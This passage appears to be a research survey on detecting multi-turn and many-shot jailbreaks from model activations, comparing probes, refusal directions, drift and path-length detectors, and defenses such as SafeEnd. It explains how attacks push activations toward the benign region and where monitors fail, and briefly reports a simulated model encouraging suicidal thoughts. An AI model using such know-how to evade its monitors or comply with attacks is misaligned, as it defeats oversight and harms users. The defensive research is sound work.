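In the Microsoft study, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes only on single-turn exchanges and measured activations at the tokens of the final reply. Husieva and Alvarez measured activations at the last token of the user's message, and they learned their best direction from complete attacks.

They also measured different quantities. Counting the tokens above a fixed boundary does not show where benign conversations lie. In the invented example below, a score above 0.5 counts as harmful.

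| Stage | Attack scores | Benign scores | Attacks classified as harmful | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.7 | 2 of 2 | 0.75 |
| Late | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0 of 2 | 1.00 |

In the late stage, the attacks scored as more benign relative to the fixed boundary, but the benign conversations' scores also fell, and the two groups became easier to separate. A detector could therefore work well late in a conversation if its developer recalibrated it on benign conversations of the same length.

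Husieva and Alvarez found that compressing a conversation into a single message generally lowered the AUC, whereas compression hardly changed the results in the Microsoft study. The choice of tokens could also explain this difference, but nobody seems to have tested both token positions on the same conversations.

#### What the rising AUC means

Husieva and Alvarez found that a model's activations contain information that distinguishes multi-turn attacks from benign conversations. They conclude that these attacks do not work by hiding harmfulness from the model, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They did not test the effect of changing the activations, so they haven't shown that the model uses this information when deciding whether to comply.

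The rise may also occur simply because, as they suggest, later messages in an attack can state the harmful aim more openly. If so, the AUC is highest where a text filter would also work best. The benign test goals, such as asking how to cook a turkey or what it costs to enter the Grand Canyon, were also easy to tell from attacks. Real chats contain much more benign content that resembles an attack.

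Directions from different attack methods had low to moderate cosine similarity, and a direction usually worked best on the method it came from. Transfer was weakest for X-Teaming. A detector trained on Crescendo conversations might therefore miss other types of attack.

#### Refusal follows a different direction

A model can have a strong harmfulness signal and still comply. Husieva and Alvarez calculated a second direction from the difference in activations between successful and failed attacks, at the marker that ends the user's turn, and used it as a rough proxy for refusal. It separated successful from failed attacks less consistently than the harmfulness direction separated its own groups, and the two directions were only weakly aligned.

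The choice of layer can also affect what a probe measures. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in layers 20 to 28. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured layer 20 in the circuit-breaker model and the last layer in the original model. A probe in a late layer may track harmfulness, refusal or both, so two studies that report a "harm signal" may be measuring different things.

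### Is the change gradual or sudden?

A detector would have several turns to raise an alarm if the activations changed slowly, but it might have no lead time if they changed suddenly.

*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports the projection of Llama-3-8B's final-layer activation onto the refusal direction during an attack called STAR. The projection was 2.35 when the harmful request was sent as a single direct prompt. During the attack, it was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.0081 after the third.

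About 94% of this decline comes before the second turn, although the paper describes it as steady. The first value comes from a different prompt, the direct request, which the attacker never sends, so a detector that starts at turn one would observe only the fall from 0.13 to slightly below zero. The large drop shows how much less the attack's opening triggers refusal than the direct request does. A trajectory score would have to detect the small later steps.

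The refusal signal does not fall in every multi-turn attack, either. In the same experiment, even the strongest ActorAttack and X-Teaming conversations kept clearly positive projections.

Earlier turns seem to have little effect when the user then openly asks for something harmful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a system that activates when a refusal-related signal is high enough. It activated on 93.0% of harmful prompts sent alone and 89.5% of those sent after a harmless exchange on a related subject. One earlier exchange is a very mild test, but the result suggests that the wording of the current message matters more than the mere presence of earlier turns.

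A student's exploratory analysis, posted online without peer review, suggests that activations change suddenly. It covers 26 long conversations with Llama-3.1-70B, of which 14 tested an instruction to avoid contractions such as "don't" and 12 tested safety instructions. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 conversations, and in 20 of these the student found a sharp change in the activations, most often near turn 10. But the student recorded activations only at every fifth turn, so a change spread over four turns would look like a jump. Breaking a style rule, as in the contraction conversations, is also very different from a jailbreak.

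A study with a larger sample still can't show whether individual conversations change gradually or suddenly if it reports only averages. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) examines replies, not activations, and finds that the share of safe replies keeps declining in conversations of up to 101 turns. Suppose ten conversations each switch from safe to unsafe in a single step, the first at turn 1, the second at turn 2, and so on. The share of safe replies would fall by ten percentage points per turn, although no conversation changed gradually. The same problem affects AUCs for early, middle and late turns. Distinguishing gradual from sudden change would require activations from every turn of many individual attacks.

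### Ordinary conversations drift too

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift in simulated conversations with no jailbreak attempt. They took a model's average activation when it answers as its usual assistant and subtracted its average activation when it plays other characters. This gives a direction, and a low projection onto it means the model is behaving less like the usual assistant.

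Three AI models each played the user in conversations with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The activations moved only slightly in conversations about coding or writing. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved far from the assistant end. This happened with every model and every simulated user.

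Lu and colleagues then tested whether the text of a user's message predicts the activations in the model's next reply. The text explained 53–77% of the variation in the reply's position along the direction, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. A reply's position therefore depended more on the latest message than on the previous position. A user who goes from fixing a spreadsheet to describing a bereavement would probably cause a large movement without any attack.

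Some of this drift is still a safety problem. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. An alarm would have been useful, even though the user was not attempting a jailbreak.

Drift also appears when someone simply adds text to a question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, took questions designed to invite common misconceptions and added one snippet of text per round for 15 rounds. Some snippets were relevant but contained subtle errors, and others were irrelevant or misleading. The "rounds" are therefore longer and longer versions of one prompt, not turns of a dialogue. In six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they measured how far the last token's activation h<sub>t</sub> at round t had moved from its value h<sub>0</sub> with no added text:

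D<sub>t</sub> = 1 − cos(h<sub>t</sub>, h<sub>0</sub>)

They report that this drift increased and then leveled off after about five to seven rounds, as did three measures of the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. Their activation figures are less regular. In Llama3-8B with relevant snippets, drift was 0.19 after one round, reached 0.24 by the third and was back to 0.21 by the fifteenth. In Qwen2.5-1.5B with irrelevant snippets, it fell from 0.14 to 0.06 by the ninth. One attention measure does level off, but it starts at about 0.67 and ends at 0.69, close to its maximum possible value. The experiment is better evidence that harmless additions move the activations than that they do so along a regular curve.

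Path length keeps growing as the activations move, even if their distance from the starting point levels off. A long, harmless conversation can therefore have a longer path than a short attack.

*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) found that long benign conversations can look like attacks when changes in activations are added up along a direction associated with unsafe behavior. If an ordinary turn moves the activations 0.2 units in that direction, a benign conversation of 20 turns would accumulate 4 units, the same as a five-turn attack that moves 0.8 units per turn. Random variation between benign turns also adds up. Removing both the average benign movement and its main directions of variation separated the attacks from the benign trajectories more clearly. Drift therefore has to be compared with the drift in ordinary conversations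 of similar length and subject before it counts as evidence of an attack.

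## What happens to activations as harmful examples fill the context?

A many-shot jailbreak builds up over examples instead of turns. In one experiment, the activations for the final request moved from the harmful side of a plot to the benign side as the researchers added examples, but the experiment stopped at 16.

### Success grows with the number of examples

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured how the strength of the attack depends on the number of examples, n. A model without safety training wrote the harmful questions and compliant answers. The researchers shuffled the pairs into one long prompt and recorded the probability that the target model assigned to a particular harmful answer. Averaged over many requests, the results followed a power law:

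−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C n<sup>−α</sup> + K

The left side is zero when the model is certain to give that answer, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly extra examples help the attacker, and K is a floor. If α is 0.5, the attacker needs four times as many examples to halve the part above the floor.

A harmful answer can become much more likely while still being rare, so success rates don't show the early increase. On Claude 2.0, the share of harmful replies stayed close to zero through eight examples and then climbed.

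| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The longest of these prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rates had not leveled off. Tests on other tasks used up to 256 examples. Further safety training, including training on short versions of the attack, made harmful answers less likely at the start but left α about the same, so a long enough prompt could still overcome the training.

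Anil and colleagues found the same kind of power law when they gave a model examples of harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions. This is a problem for detection because adapting to a run of examples is normal behavior. A company that pastes 100 sample customer-service replies into a prompt relies on it. A detector therefore has to identify what the model is adapting to.

#### Newer models

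*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues measured success rates with 32 to 256 examples on four models, all released before 2026. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose steadily from 22.0% to 39.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples, so adding more examples did not always raise the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were more resistant, at 10.7% and 12.1% with 256 examples. The exact figures may be unreliable, because Chen and colleagues also report 63.5% and 39.5% as results for 32 examples, which conflicts with their curves.

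Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and concluded that context length matters most. Repeated examples, and even random filler text, could get past a model's safety training. This fits poorly with a result from Anil and colleagues. In their tests, examples about discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 produce deceptive content, but a diverse set with no deceptive examples did. Both results may hold, since the two groups used different models and prompts. But if filler text is sometimes enough, a shift in activations during a long prompt may be partly due to the prompt's length rather than its harmful content.

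### The drift of a fixed request

Chen and colleagues plotted how the final-token activations of a fixed harmful request changed as the number of examples in the context rose from 1 to 16. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They fitted two directions using only a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts without any context, then projected the many-shot prompts onto them.

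With one example, the activations lay among those of harmful prompts. With 16, they formed a separate cluster on the benign side. The clusters for two, four and eight examples lay in order between these two groups. The pattern held in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues describe the drift as close to linear and conclude that each example adds a small, consistent shift.

The experiment has no control with harmless examples. Earlier studies found that adding ordinary text or conversation also moves a model's activations, sometimes toward the benign side. If 16 questions about gardening moved the same request's activations equally far, the drift would be weak evidence of an effect specific to harmful examples. Chen and colleagues also don't state which layer they measured or how many requests they used.

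A two-dimensional plot can miss much of the information in activations that have thousands of dimensions. The first two principal components capture the largest differences among the isolated prompts, which may include topic or wording as well as harm. A request could cross the boundary in the plot but still be easy to identify as harmful in a dimension the plot leaves out. A probe trained on requests with long contexts could test whether this happens.

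The range of 16 examples is also short for an attack that researchers have tested with hundreds. Chen and colleagues report success rates only from 32 examples upward, so it isn't clear how often the models complied when the activations crossed over. Sixteen examples rarely worked on Claude 2.0, a different model.

The number of examples doubled at each step of the tests, which affects what "linear" means. If each doubling moved the activations by the same distance, examples 9 through 16 together moved them only as far as the second example did alone. The effect of each added example would then shrink quickly, contrary to the idea of a consistent push.

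### Is reading the examples like training on them?

Chen and colleagues explain the drift as "implicit fine-tuning", in which harmful examples in the prompt move the activations in the same direction as training the model on them would.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's parameters θ. For each example i, it computes the gradient g<sub>i</sub> of the model's error on the harmful answer and moves the parameters the opposite way. To a first approximation, N examples add up:

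θ<sub>harmful</sub> = θ − λ(g<sub>1</sub> + … + g<sub>N</sub>)

Here λ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

Reading a prompt leaves the parameters unchanged, so the argument needs a way to describe context as a change in parameters. Chen and colleagues take one from earlier research on how models learn from examples in a prompt. Suppose a layer multiplies its input A by a matrix of weights W, and the context changes that input to A + Δ. The result is the same as if the input had stayed at A and the weights had changed:

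W(A + Δ) = W′A, where W′ = W + (WΔ)A<sup>T</sup> / ‖A‖²

Repeating this for every token in the context produces a series of small changes to the weights, which looks like training on one piece of text after another.

They then treat the request's activation after N examples as the activation it would have after one training step of size η, using the average gradient. If the step is small, the change is approximately:

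ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub>Z(x) g<sub>i</sub>

Z(x) is the activation for the request x, and ∇<sub>θ</sub>Z(x) describes how it responds to small changes in the parameters. In this formula, each harmful example shifts the activation as training on that example would.

#### Where the argument falls short

The formula for W′ holds algebraically for any text, so a cake recipe placed before the request also produces "weight changes" of this kind. The formula doesn't show that the changes caused by harmful examples match the gradients from training on harmful answers. Chen and colleagues introduce that link only at the last step, by defining the activation in context as the result of such a training step. They don't report a direct test, which would fine-tune the model on the same examples and check whether its activations move in the same direction.

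A second problem is that the formula averages over examples, so it doesn't predict a drift that grows with N unless the step size η also grows. Adding examples makes the average less noisy but doesn't make it larger. If every example pushes the activation by the same amount u, the average push is u whether there is one example or 256, whereas a sum over N examples would give Nu.

If η grew in proportion to N, the average would turn back into the sum used in ordinary fine-tuning. But the approximation holds only for small η, so it would be least reliable for the longest prompts, where the attack is usually strongest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation leaves out details of the architecture and safety training. Their argument suggests a direction for the drift but doesn't explain how it grows.

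#### Attention could produce a similar pattern

Anil and colleagues' paper includes a simple model of another way an average can grow. In transformers, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, dividing a fixed amount of attention among them. Suppose one head divides its attention among the n examples and a special token at the start of the text. If the start token receives w times as much attention as one example, the examples together receive a share of n/(n + w).

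With an illustrative value of w = 4, the examples' share is 20% with one example, 33% with two, 50% with four, 67% with eight and 80% with 16. Each doubling adds 13 to 17 percentage points, so the increase would look like a steady drift on a plot such as Chen and colleagues'. But the share would reach 94% at 64 examples and could then rise by only 6 more points. In this model, the gap between the attack's success probability and its final value shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

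Anil and colleagues left it to future work to test whether real models behave this way. An experiment that keeps the request fixed and varies the number of examples up to 256 could help distinguish the explanations, because a drift that levels off would count against the idea that each example shifts the activations by the same amount.

#### Examples as accumulating evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, build the growth into their account from the start. They treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, for example that it should answer as a psychopathic character or as its normal self. Each matching example adds evidence for the character. If p is the probability of an in-character answer, then:

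log(p / (1 − p)) = b + γN<sup>1−β</sup>

The starting value b is usually negative, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and β makes later examples count for less. With b = −6, γ = 1 and β = 0.5, p is 0.2% with no examples, 5% with nine, 50% with 36 and 95% with 81. The left side of the equation rises with each added example, but the model's behavior changes mostly in the middle of this range.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this with up to 128 examples, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using yes/no questions about five personas. They also steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which shifted the left side of the formula by a roughly constant amount. They fitted the formula to some steering strengths, and its predictions for the others correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples it took for the in-character answer to become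 more likely than not.

A detector could give early warning if some direction in the activations tracked the left side of the formula, because the activation along that direction would rise well before the model complied. The steering results make this plausible, since pushing the activations along one direction had the same kind of effect as adding examples. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to the model's answers and did not follow its activations as N increased. They also fitted b and γ separately for each persona, and a detector facing a new attack wouldn't know either value. Yes/no questions about personality are also very different from detailed harmful instructions.

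### One safety example after the request

Chen and colleagues used their theory to design a defense called SafeEnd, which adds one fixed example of a harmful question and a refusal after the attacker's request. On HarmBench, this lowered the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate fell from about 10% to between 4% and 5%.

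Chen and colleagues say that the added example moves the request's activation back to the safe region. But an example placed after the request can affect only the activations of later tokens, including those where the model starts its reply, because the request's own activations depend only on earlier text.

The attack succeeded on Llama 58.0% of the time when the example came at the start of the prompt and 42.5% when the same example came in the middle. Anil and colleagues saw a similar contrast on Claude 2.0 with 205-example prompts. Twenty refusals placed before the attack lowered its success rate from 61% to 54%, while plain warnings placed before and after it lowered the rate to 2%. A warning isn't a training example, so SafeEnd's success only weakly supports the fine-tuning theory. SafeEnd may have worked because text close to the reply has more influence on it.

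### What a detector could measure in one prompt

A detector can't vary the number of examples as the drift study did, so it has to get its comparison from somewhere else.

#### The request with and without its context

One option is to run the model twice, once on the full prompt and once on the final request alone. Let v be a direction that points toward harmful prompts, a(x) the activation at the end of the request x alone, and a(C, x) the activation at the same token when the context C comes first. A possible score is:

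s = v·a(x) − v·a(C, x)

If the request scores 3 alone and −1 after the examples, s is 4. A high s means the context has made a harmful-looking request appear more benign. The extra run takes little compute because the request is usually short. This score follows naturally from Chen and colleagues' experiment, but they did not test it as a detector.

The detector first has to find the request, which may be the last line of one very long message. The attacker chooses the layout, so software that looks for the standard "user" and "assistant" labels could miss where the request begins. When Anil and colleagues swapped these labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", adding examples strengthened the attack at about the same rate.

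Legitimate context can also produce a high score. "How do I kill it?" may look harmful alone, but it is an ordinary question after a log from a frozen computer program. The context rightly makes the request look more benign, but the score doesn't distinguish this case from an attack.

To correct for length, the developer could replace the request-only run with one that puts neutral text B of the same length before the request:

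s′ = v·a(B, x) − v·a(C, x)

This version needs a second long run. Kim and colleagues report that filler text alone can weaken a model's safety training, so this version could also remove part of the signal. Subtracting a contextual baseline made Sheta and colleagues' gradient detector worse, so either version may fail to help.

Any test should include a simpler baseline that scores only the final request. In a standard many-shot attack, this request is openly harmful, and an ordinary probe may catch it once it is separated from the examples. The comparison is worth adding only if it catches attacks that the baseline misses or raises fewer false alarms. It is unlikely to help with Crescendo, where the last message can look harmless without its context.

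#### Positions inside the prompt

The other option is to run the model once on the full prompt and record the activation at the end of each example. Each activation can reflect only the examples up to that point, so together they form a trajectory. Anil and colleagues use the same property to save computation. One run over a prompt with k examples gives them the probability of each of the k answers, given everything before it.

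However, they average these probabilities over many shuffled prompts, and a detector has only one prompt. Each example also contains a different question, whereas Chen and colleagues held the request fixed. A jump from one example to the next may therefore reflect only a change of subject.

Measuring at a token that recurs before every answer, such as the "assistant" label, would remove some of this variation. Anil and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the "user" and "assistant" labels with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". They compared the activations at those words with a direction that separates the two normal labels, averaging over 100 conversations at layer 27 of a 60-layer model. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at the new words came to match the roles they stood for. The values at the normal labels changed little.

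This shows that a model's activations can reveal it adapting to a pattern within a single prompt. But the direction measured who was speaking, and the change took only a few exchanges. A detector would need a direction for harm or compliance along which activations keep shifting over dozens of examples, or at least stay clearly different from those in harmless prompts.

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) instead tracks entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is, across the tokens of a prompt. The entropy is computed from an intermediate layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In an example from layer 22, a jailbreak and a safe prompt had similar overall entropy, but only the jailbreak showed a steady trend from token to token. An average over the prompt would miss this difference. However, a long list of similarly formatted examples might also produce a trend, whether or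 not the examples are harmful, because the model can predict repeated patterns more easily.

*TrajGuard* tracks the reply, so it doesn't need to find the request. It builds its benign and harmful reference regions from the activations of ordinary instructions, then measures how far each reply token's activation moves toward the harmful region. This might work even if the examples have made the request look benign, but the reply also comes after those examples, so they could shift its activations too.

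No published study seems to have tested a trajectory detector on prompts with tens or hundreds of harmful examples. Probes designed for long contexts are the nearest alternative, but they pool evidence across tokens instead of measuring drift. A fair test would include benign prompts that are as long and repetitive as the attacks. Some would also contain harmful text, such as a moderation team's prompt with 100 abusive messages and the correct label for each. Such a prompt shares much of its vocabulary with a many-shot jailbreak, but its examples teach the model to label abuse rather than produce it.

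## How can movement between turns be turned into a detection score?

A detector that records one activation per user message can measure how far the activations move between consecutive messages. Kulkarni's Latent Adversarial Detection (LAD), described in a single-author preprint from April 2026, uses these distances. LAD summarizes the movement in five numbers per turn and gives them to a classifier along with the activation itself. On synthetic conversations, adding the five numbers raised the share of attacks caught from 76.2% to 93.8%. Some of this gain may come from conversation length, because most of the five numbers tend to change as a conversation goes on, whether or not it is an attack.

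### Five features per turn

At each user message, LAD computes five features from the last-token activation v<sub>t</sub> and those from earlier messages. The drift Δ<sub>t</sub> is v<sub>t</sub> − v<sub>t−1</sub>, and ‖Δ<sub>t</sub>‖ is its length.

| Feature | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Drift magnitude | ‖Δ<sub>t</sub>‖ | Distance moved since the previous user message |
| Cosine similarity | cos(v<sub>t</sub>, v<sub>t−1</sub>) | How closely the last two activations point the same way |
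| Path length | C<sub>t</sub> = ‖Δ<sub>2</sub>‖ + … + ‖Δ<sub>t</sub>‖ | Total distance moved so far |
| Acceleration | ‖Δ<sub>t</sub>‖ − ‖Δ<sub>t−1</sub>‖ | Whether the latest step was longer than the one before |
| Mean drift | C<sub>t</sub> / (t − 1) | Average distance per step |

The first message has nothing before it, so LAD sets its cosine similarity to 1 and the other features to 0.

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, and the four user messages in a conversation produced (1, 0), (1, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 4).

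| Turn | Activation | Drift | Cosine | Path length | Acceleration | Mean drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 2 | 0.89 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | (3, 4) | 3 | 0.82 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The path length is 6, but the straight-line distance from the first activation to the last is only about 4.5, because the path changes direction. Cosine similarity also provides information that drift doesn't. The second step is twice as long as the first, but its cosine is closer to 1 because the activation's angle changed less.

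None of the five features records where the activation is or what it is moving toward. Kulkarni reports that only the size of the drift, not its direction, carried a consistent signal in his data. He calls the pattern "adversarial restlessness". His explanation is that an attacker has to build trust, then steer the conversation, then make the harmful request, and that each change of phase moves the activation to a different region. In the synthetic attacks, drift spiked to between 2 and 14 times its level in benign conversations.

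### From features to an alarm

The classifier receives the full activation plus the five features, which comes to 5,125 numbers for Qwen 2.5 32B, whose activations have 5,120. Kulkarni uses XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A tree applies a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the path length exceeds some value. LAD uses 300 trees with up to six tests in a row, and together they give each user turn a score between 0 and 1. LAD flags the conversation if any turn scores above 0.5.

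In a second version, a small neural network first compresses the activation to 128 numbers. It learns to place turns with the same label close together even when their writing styles differ. Both versions use the same five features.

#### Benign, pivoting and adversarial turns

A classifier needs labeled examples, so Kulkarni had another language model, Qwen3-235B, write 1,125 conversations for training and 797 for testing, and label each turn as benign, pivoting or adversarial. In one example, the turns labeled benign are a user's questions about cloud providers, security practices and costs. In the pivoting turns, which steer toward the harmful request, the user asks how monitoring tools detect suspicious activity and what would happen if someone wanted to avoid detection.

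The six categories of attack are gradual escalation, trust building, fabricated evidence, accumulating role-play, harmful plans split into pieces, and misuse of the model's access to tools. The benign conversations cover many of the same subjects, such as securing a power grid or plotting a thriller about cybercrime, so the classifier can't rely on topic alone.

To check the labels, Kulkarni had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro relabel 50 conversations (531 turns) without seeing the original labels. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Each judge scored between 0.66 and 0.69 against the original labels, and the judges agreed with one another slightly more, at 0.75 to 0.78. Pivoting was the hardest label, and the judges identified between 65% and 86% of the turns originally labeled as pivoting.

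Kulkarni takes this difficulty as a reason to use activations, since the text of a pivoting turn can be ambiguous. The labels may also be part of the problem. The model that wrote each attack was writing toward a set goal and could label a turn "pivoting" because of what came next, even if nothing in the turn showed a pivot. No human readers took part in the check.

When Kulkarni labeled whole conversations as either benign or adversarial, the classifier caught every synthetic attack but flagged 50–59% of benign conversations. With the three turn-by-turn labels, it caught 96–98% of attacks and flagged 0.5–2% of benign conversations. Whole-conversation labels mark every turn of an attack as adversarial, including the ordinary questions at the start, so the classifier learns to flag ordinary questions. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the pivoting label, because labeling each turn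 as benign or adversarial might fix most of the problem. A fairer test would keep the turn-by-turn labels and merge pivoting with one of the other two.

### Position and distance traveled

LAD's results show that activations move more during an attack than during a benign conversation, while Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the activations for a harmful reply looked benign after a Crescendo conversation. Both can be true because the first result is about the distance activations travel and the second is about their position.

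In the example above, suppose a snapshot probe raises an alarm when the first coordinate exceeds 4. The four activations have first coordinates of 1, 1, 3 and 3, so the probe never raises an alarm. A path-length detector with a threshold of 5 raises one at turn 4. Path length would keep growing even if a conversation circled inside the benign region indefinitely.

*TrajGuard* reports that the activations for jailbreaks often overlap with those for benign prompts at the end of the prompt, and move toward the harmful region only as the model writes its reply. A detector that checks the position at the end of the prompt would therefore miss many of these attacks.

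These findings come from different models, attacks and tokens, and LAD does not show that its own attacks stay in the benign region. The snapshot probe caught 76.2% of those attacks from the activation alone, so the activation's position must carry a good deal of information in this dataset. Most of the synthetic attacks end in an openly harmful request, which a snapshot probe has a good chance of catching.

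The formula for path length adds up a trajectory's steps wherever they occur, so it can't distinguish a trajectory that leaves the region occupied by benign conversations from one that moves around inside it. Kulkarni calls this region the "safe manifold" and describes path length as the total distance traveled from it, but the formula doesn't refer to any region.

#### Adding up movement in one direction

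*NeuroFilter*, first posted in January 2026, also adds up turn-to-turn changes, but the sum measures something else. It learns a direction w from the changes in attacks and benign conversations. At each turn it takes the part of the change that lies along w, which can be positive or negative, and adds it to a running total:

S<sub>t</sub> = (v<sub>2</sub> − v<sub>1</sub>)·w + (v<sub>3</sub> − v<sub>2</sub>)·w + … + (v<sub>t</sub> − v<sub>t−1</sub>)·w = (v<sub>t</sub> − v<sub>1</sub>)·w

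The intermediate activations cancel out, so S<sub>t</sub> depends only on the first and last activations. It is therefore a position score, measured relative to the start of the conversation. If the four-turn example returned to (1, 0) at turn 5, S<sub>t</sub> would be 0 for any direction w, while the path length would rise from 6 to about 10.5.

*NeuroFilter* reports a test on 80 synthetic conversations in which an insurance agent asked an assistant about a patient. In the attacks, the agent tried to obtain medical information that the assistant was not supposed to share. Every conversation had 20 turns, so length could not help distinguish attacks from benign conversations. After training on half of the conversations, the method detected every attack in the other half within three turns in each of three models, with few false alarms. Its best accuracy also exceeded 90% on a set of 450 benign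 conversations and 450 attacks that split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

Detection within three turns of a 20-turn conversation is early, so these attacks may not have been very gradual. The attackers' opening questions may already have differed from those of the benign agents, in which case the detector would hardly have needed to accumulate evidence across turns. The test set was also small, with 40 conversations.

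The same paper compares a probe trained on turn-to-turn changes with one trained on total displacement from the first activation. Both did well. The probe trained on changes raised one false alarm on the insurance conversations and missed no Crescendo attacks, while the displacement probe raised no false alarms but missed two attacks. The paper calls this comparison preliminary, and a difference of three conversations is too small to show that training on changes is better.

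LAD and *NeuroFilter* also differ in whether direction is useful. *NeuroFilter* depends on it, whereas Kulkarni found that it didn't help LAD. This may be because the attacks differ. The insurance attacks in *NeuroFilter* all have a similar aim, so they may push the activations in a similar direction. LAD's six categories have many different aims, so their directions may not line up. *NeuroFilter* supports this explanation, because it found that the directions for two kinds of privacy violation were nearly at right angles in the same model.

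### How much do the features add?

The main result is that adding the five features to the snapshot probe raised the share of synthetic attacks caught from 76.2% to 93.8%. At that detection rate, LAD flagged 3.5% of benign conversations. Kulkarni used a threshold of 0.5 for both versions and did not adjust it on the test data. But two classifiers with the same threshold can have different false positive rates, so some of the 17.6-point gain could come from flagging more conversations overall, including benign ones. Comparing detection rates at equal false positive rates would settle this.

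The five features are useful only when combined with the activation. A classifier using the features alone caught 89.6% of attacks, close to the full result, but its false positive rates in Kulkarni's tests were 57–74%, too high for practical use. The combination may work because the activation indicates what kind of conversation is taking place. A drift of 3 might be ordinary when someone is planning a novel but unusual when someone is asking about invoices.

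Kulkarni also tested path length without a trained classifier, by flagging every conversation whose path exceeds a threshold. The test set had 1,797 conversations, including real chats and SafeDialBench attacks as well as the synthetic data. Across the four models he tested, the threshold caught 99–100% of attacks but also flagged 29–62% of benign conversations. On the same set, the full LAD classifier caught 85–89% of attacks and flagged 2.4–4.0% of benign conversations. Attacks tend to have long paths in this data, but many benign conversations also have paths long enough to exceed the threshold.

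The synthetic results probably overstate how well LAD would detect attacks from another source, because the same model wrote the training and test conversations from similar instructions. LAD may also be partly detecting changes of subject. The instructions for attacks asked for a subtle and gradual shift, while those for benign conversations asked only for a discussion that stays clearly benign throughout. Lu and colleagues found that ordinary changes of topic can move a model's activations a long way. Testing LAD on benign conversations that switch abruptly from, say, a tax return to a birthday party would help show whether it is detecting these changes.

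The replies in these conversations also came from Qwen3-235B, not from the models whose activations LAD measured. This is less of a concern because Lampinen and colleagues found that replayed conversations change activations much as live ones do, although they tested factual accuracy rather than attacks.

### Long conversations have long paths

Path length never decreases as a conversation continues, so a long benign conversation can have the same path length as a short attack. The attack in the example reached a path length of 6 in four turns. A benign conversation of 13 turns also reaches 6 if it moves 0.5 units between turns, because it has 12 steps.

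Mean drift separates these two, at 2 for the attack and 0.5 for the benign conversation, but it is weaker on long attacks with ordinary openings. If an attack moves 0.5 units in each of eight steps and then 2 units in each of two more, its mean drift is only 0.8, and a lively benign conversation could easily have the same average. In LAD's synthetic attacks, the first openly harmful turn comes late, so most of the steps in the average come before it. The drift magnitude of the latest step leaves out those earlier steps, but it can also be large because the user changed the subject.

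A path-length threshold set on longer attacks could miss short ones while flagging ordinary users who chat for an hour. The successful Crescendo conversations that Sheta and colleagues collected averaged only about two steps, and an attack that short would have to move about 3 units per step to reach a path length of 6.

#### When length explains nearly everything

*PsychoPass* measured how large this effect can be. It computed path length in the same way, by adding up the distances between consecutive points, but used text embeddings instead of activations. It also compared successful Crescendo attacks with failed ones, rather than comparing attacks with benign chats.

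The dataset contained 7,525 attacks on four models, with each attack limited to eight turns. A classifier given the shape of each trajectory and the number of turns predicted which attacks had succeeded with an AUC of 0.991. Removing the number of turns left the AUC at 0.991, because the classifier could use path length instead. A successful attack stops when it succeeds, after 3.3 turns on average, while a failed one continues to the limit, so a long path was a sign of failure in this dataset.

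When the researchers compared only the first six turns of conversations at least six turns long, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, so some real signal remained, but most of the original performance had come from conversation length. Even with only the first two turns, the AUC was 0.61.

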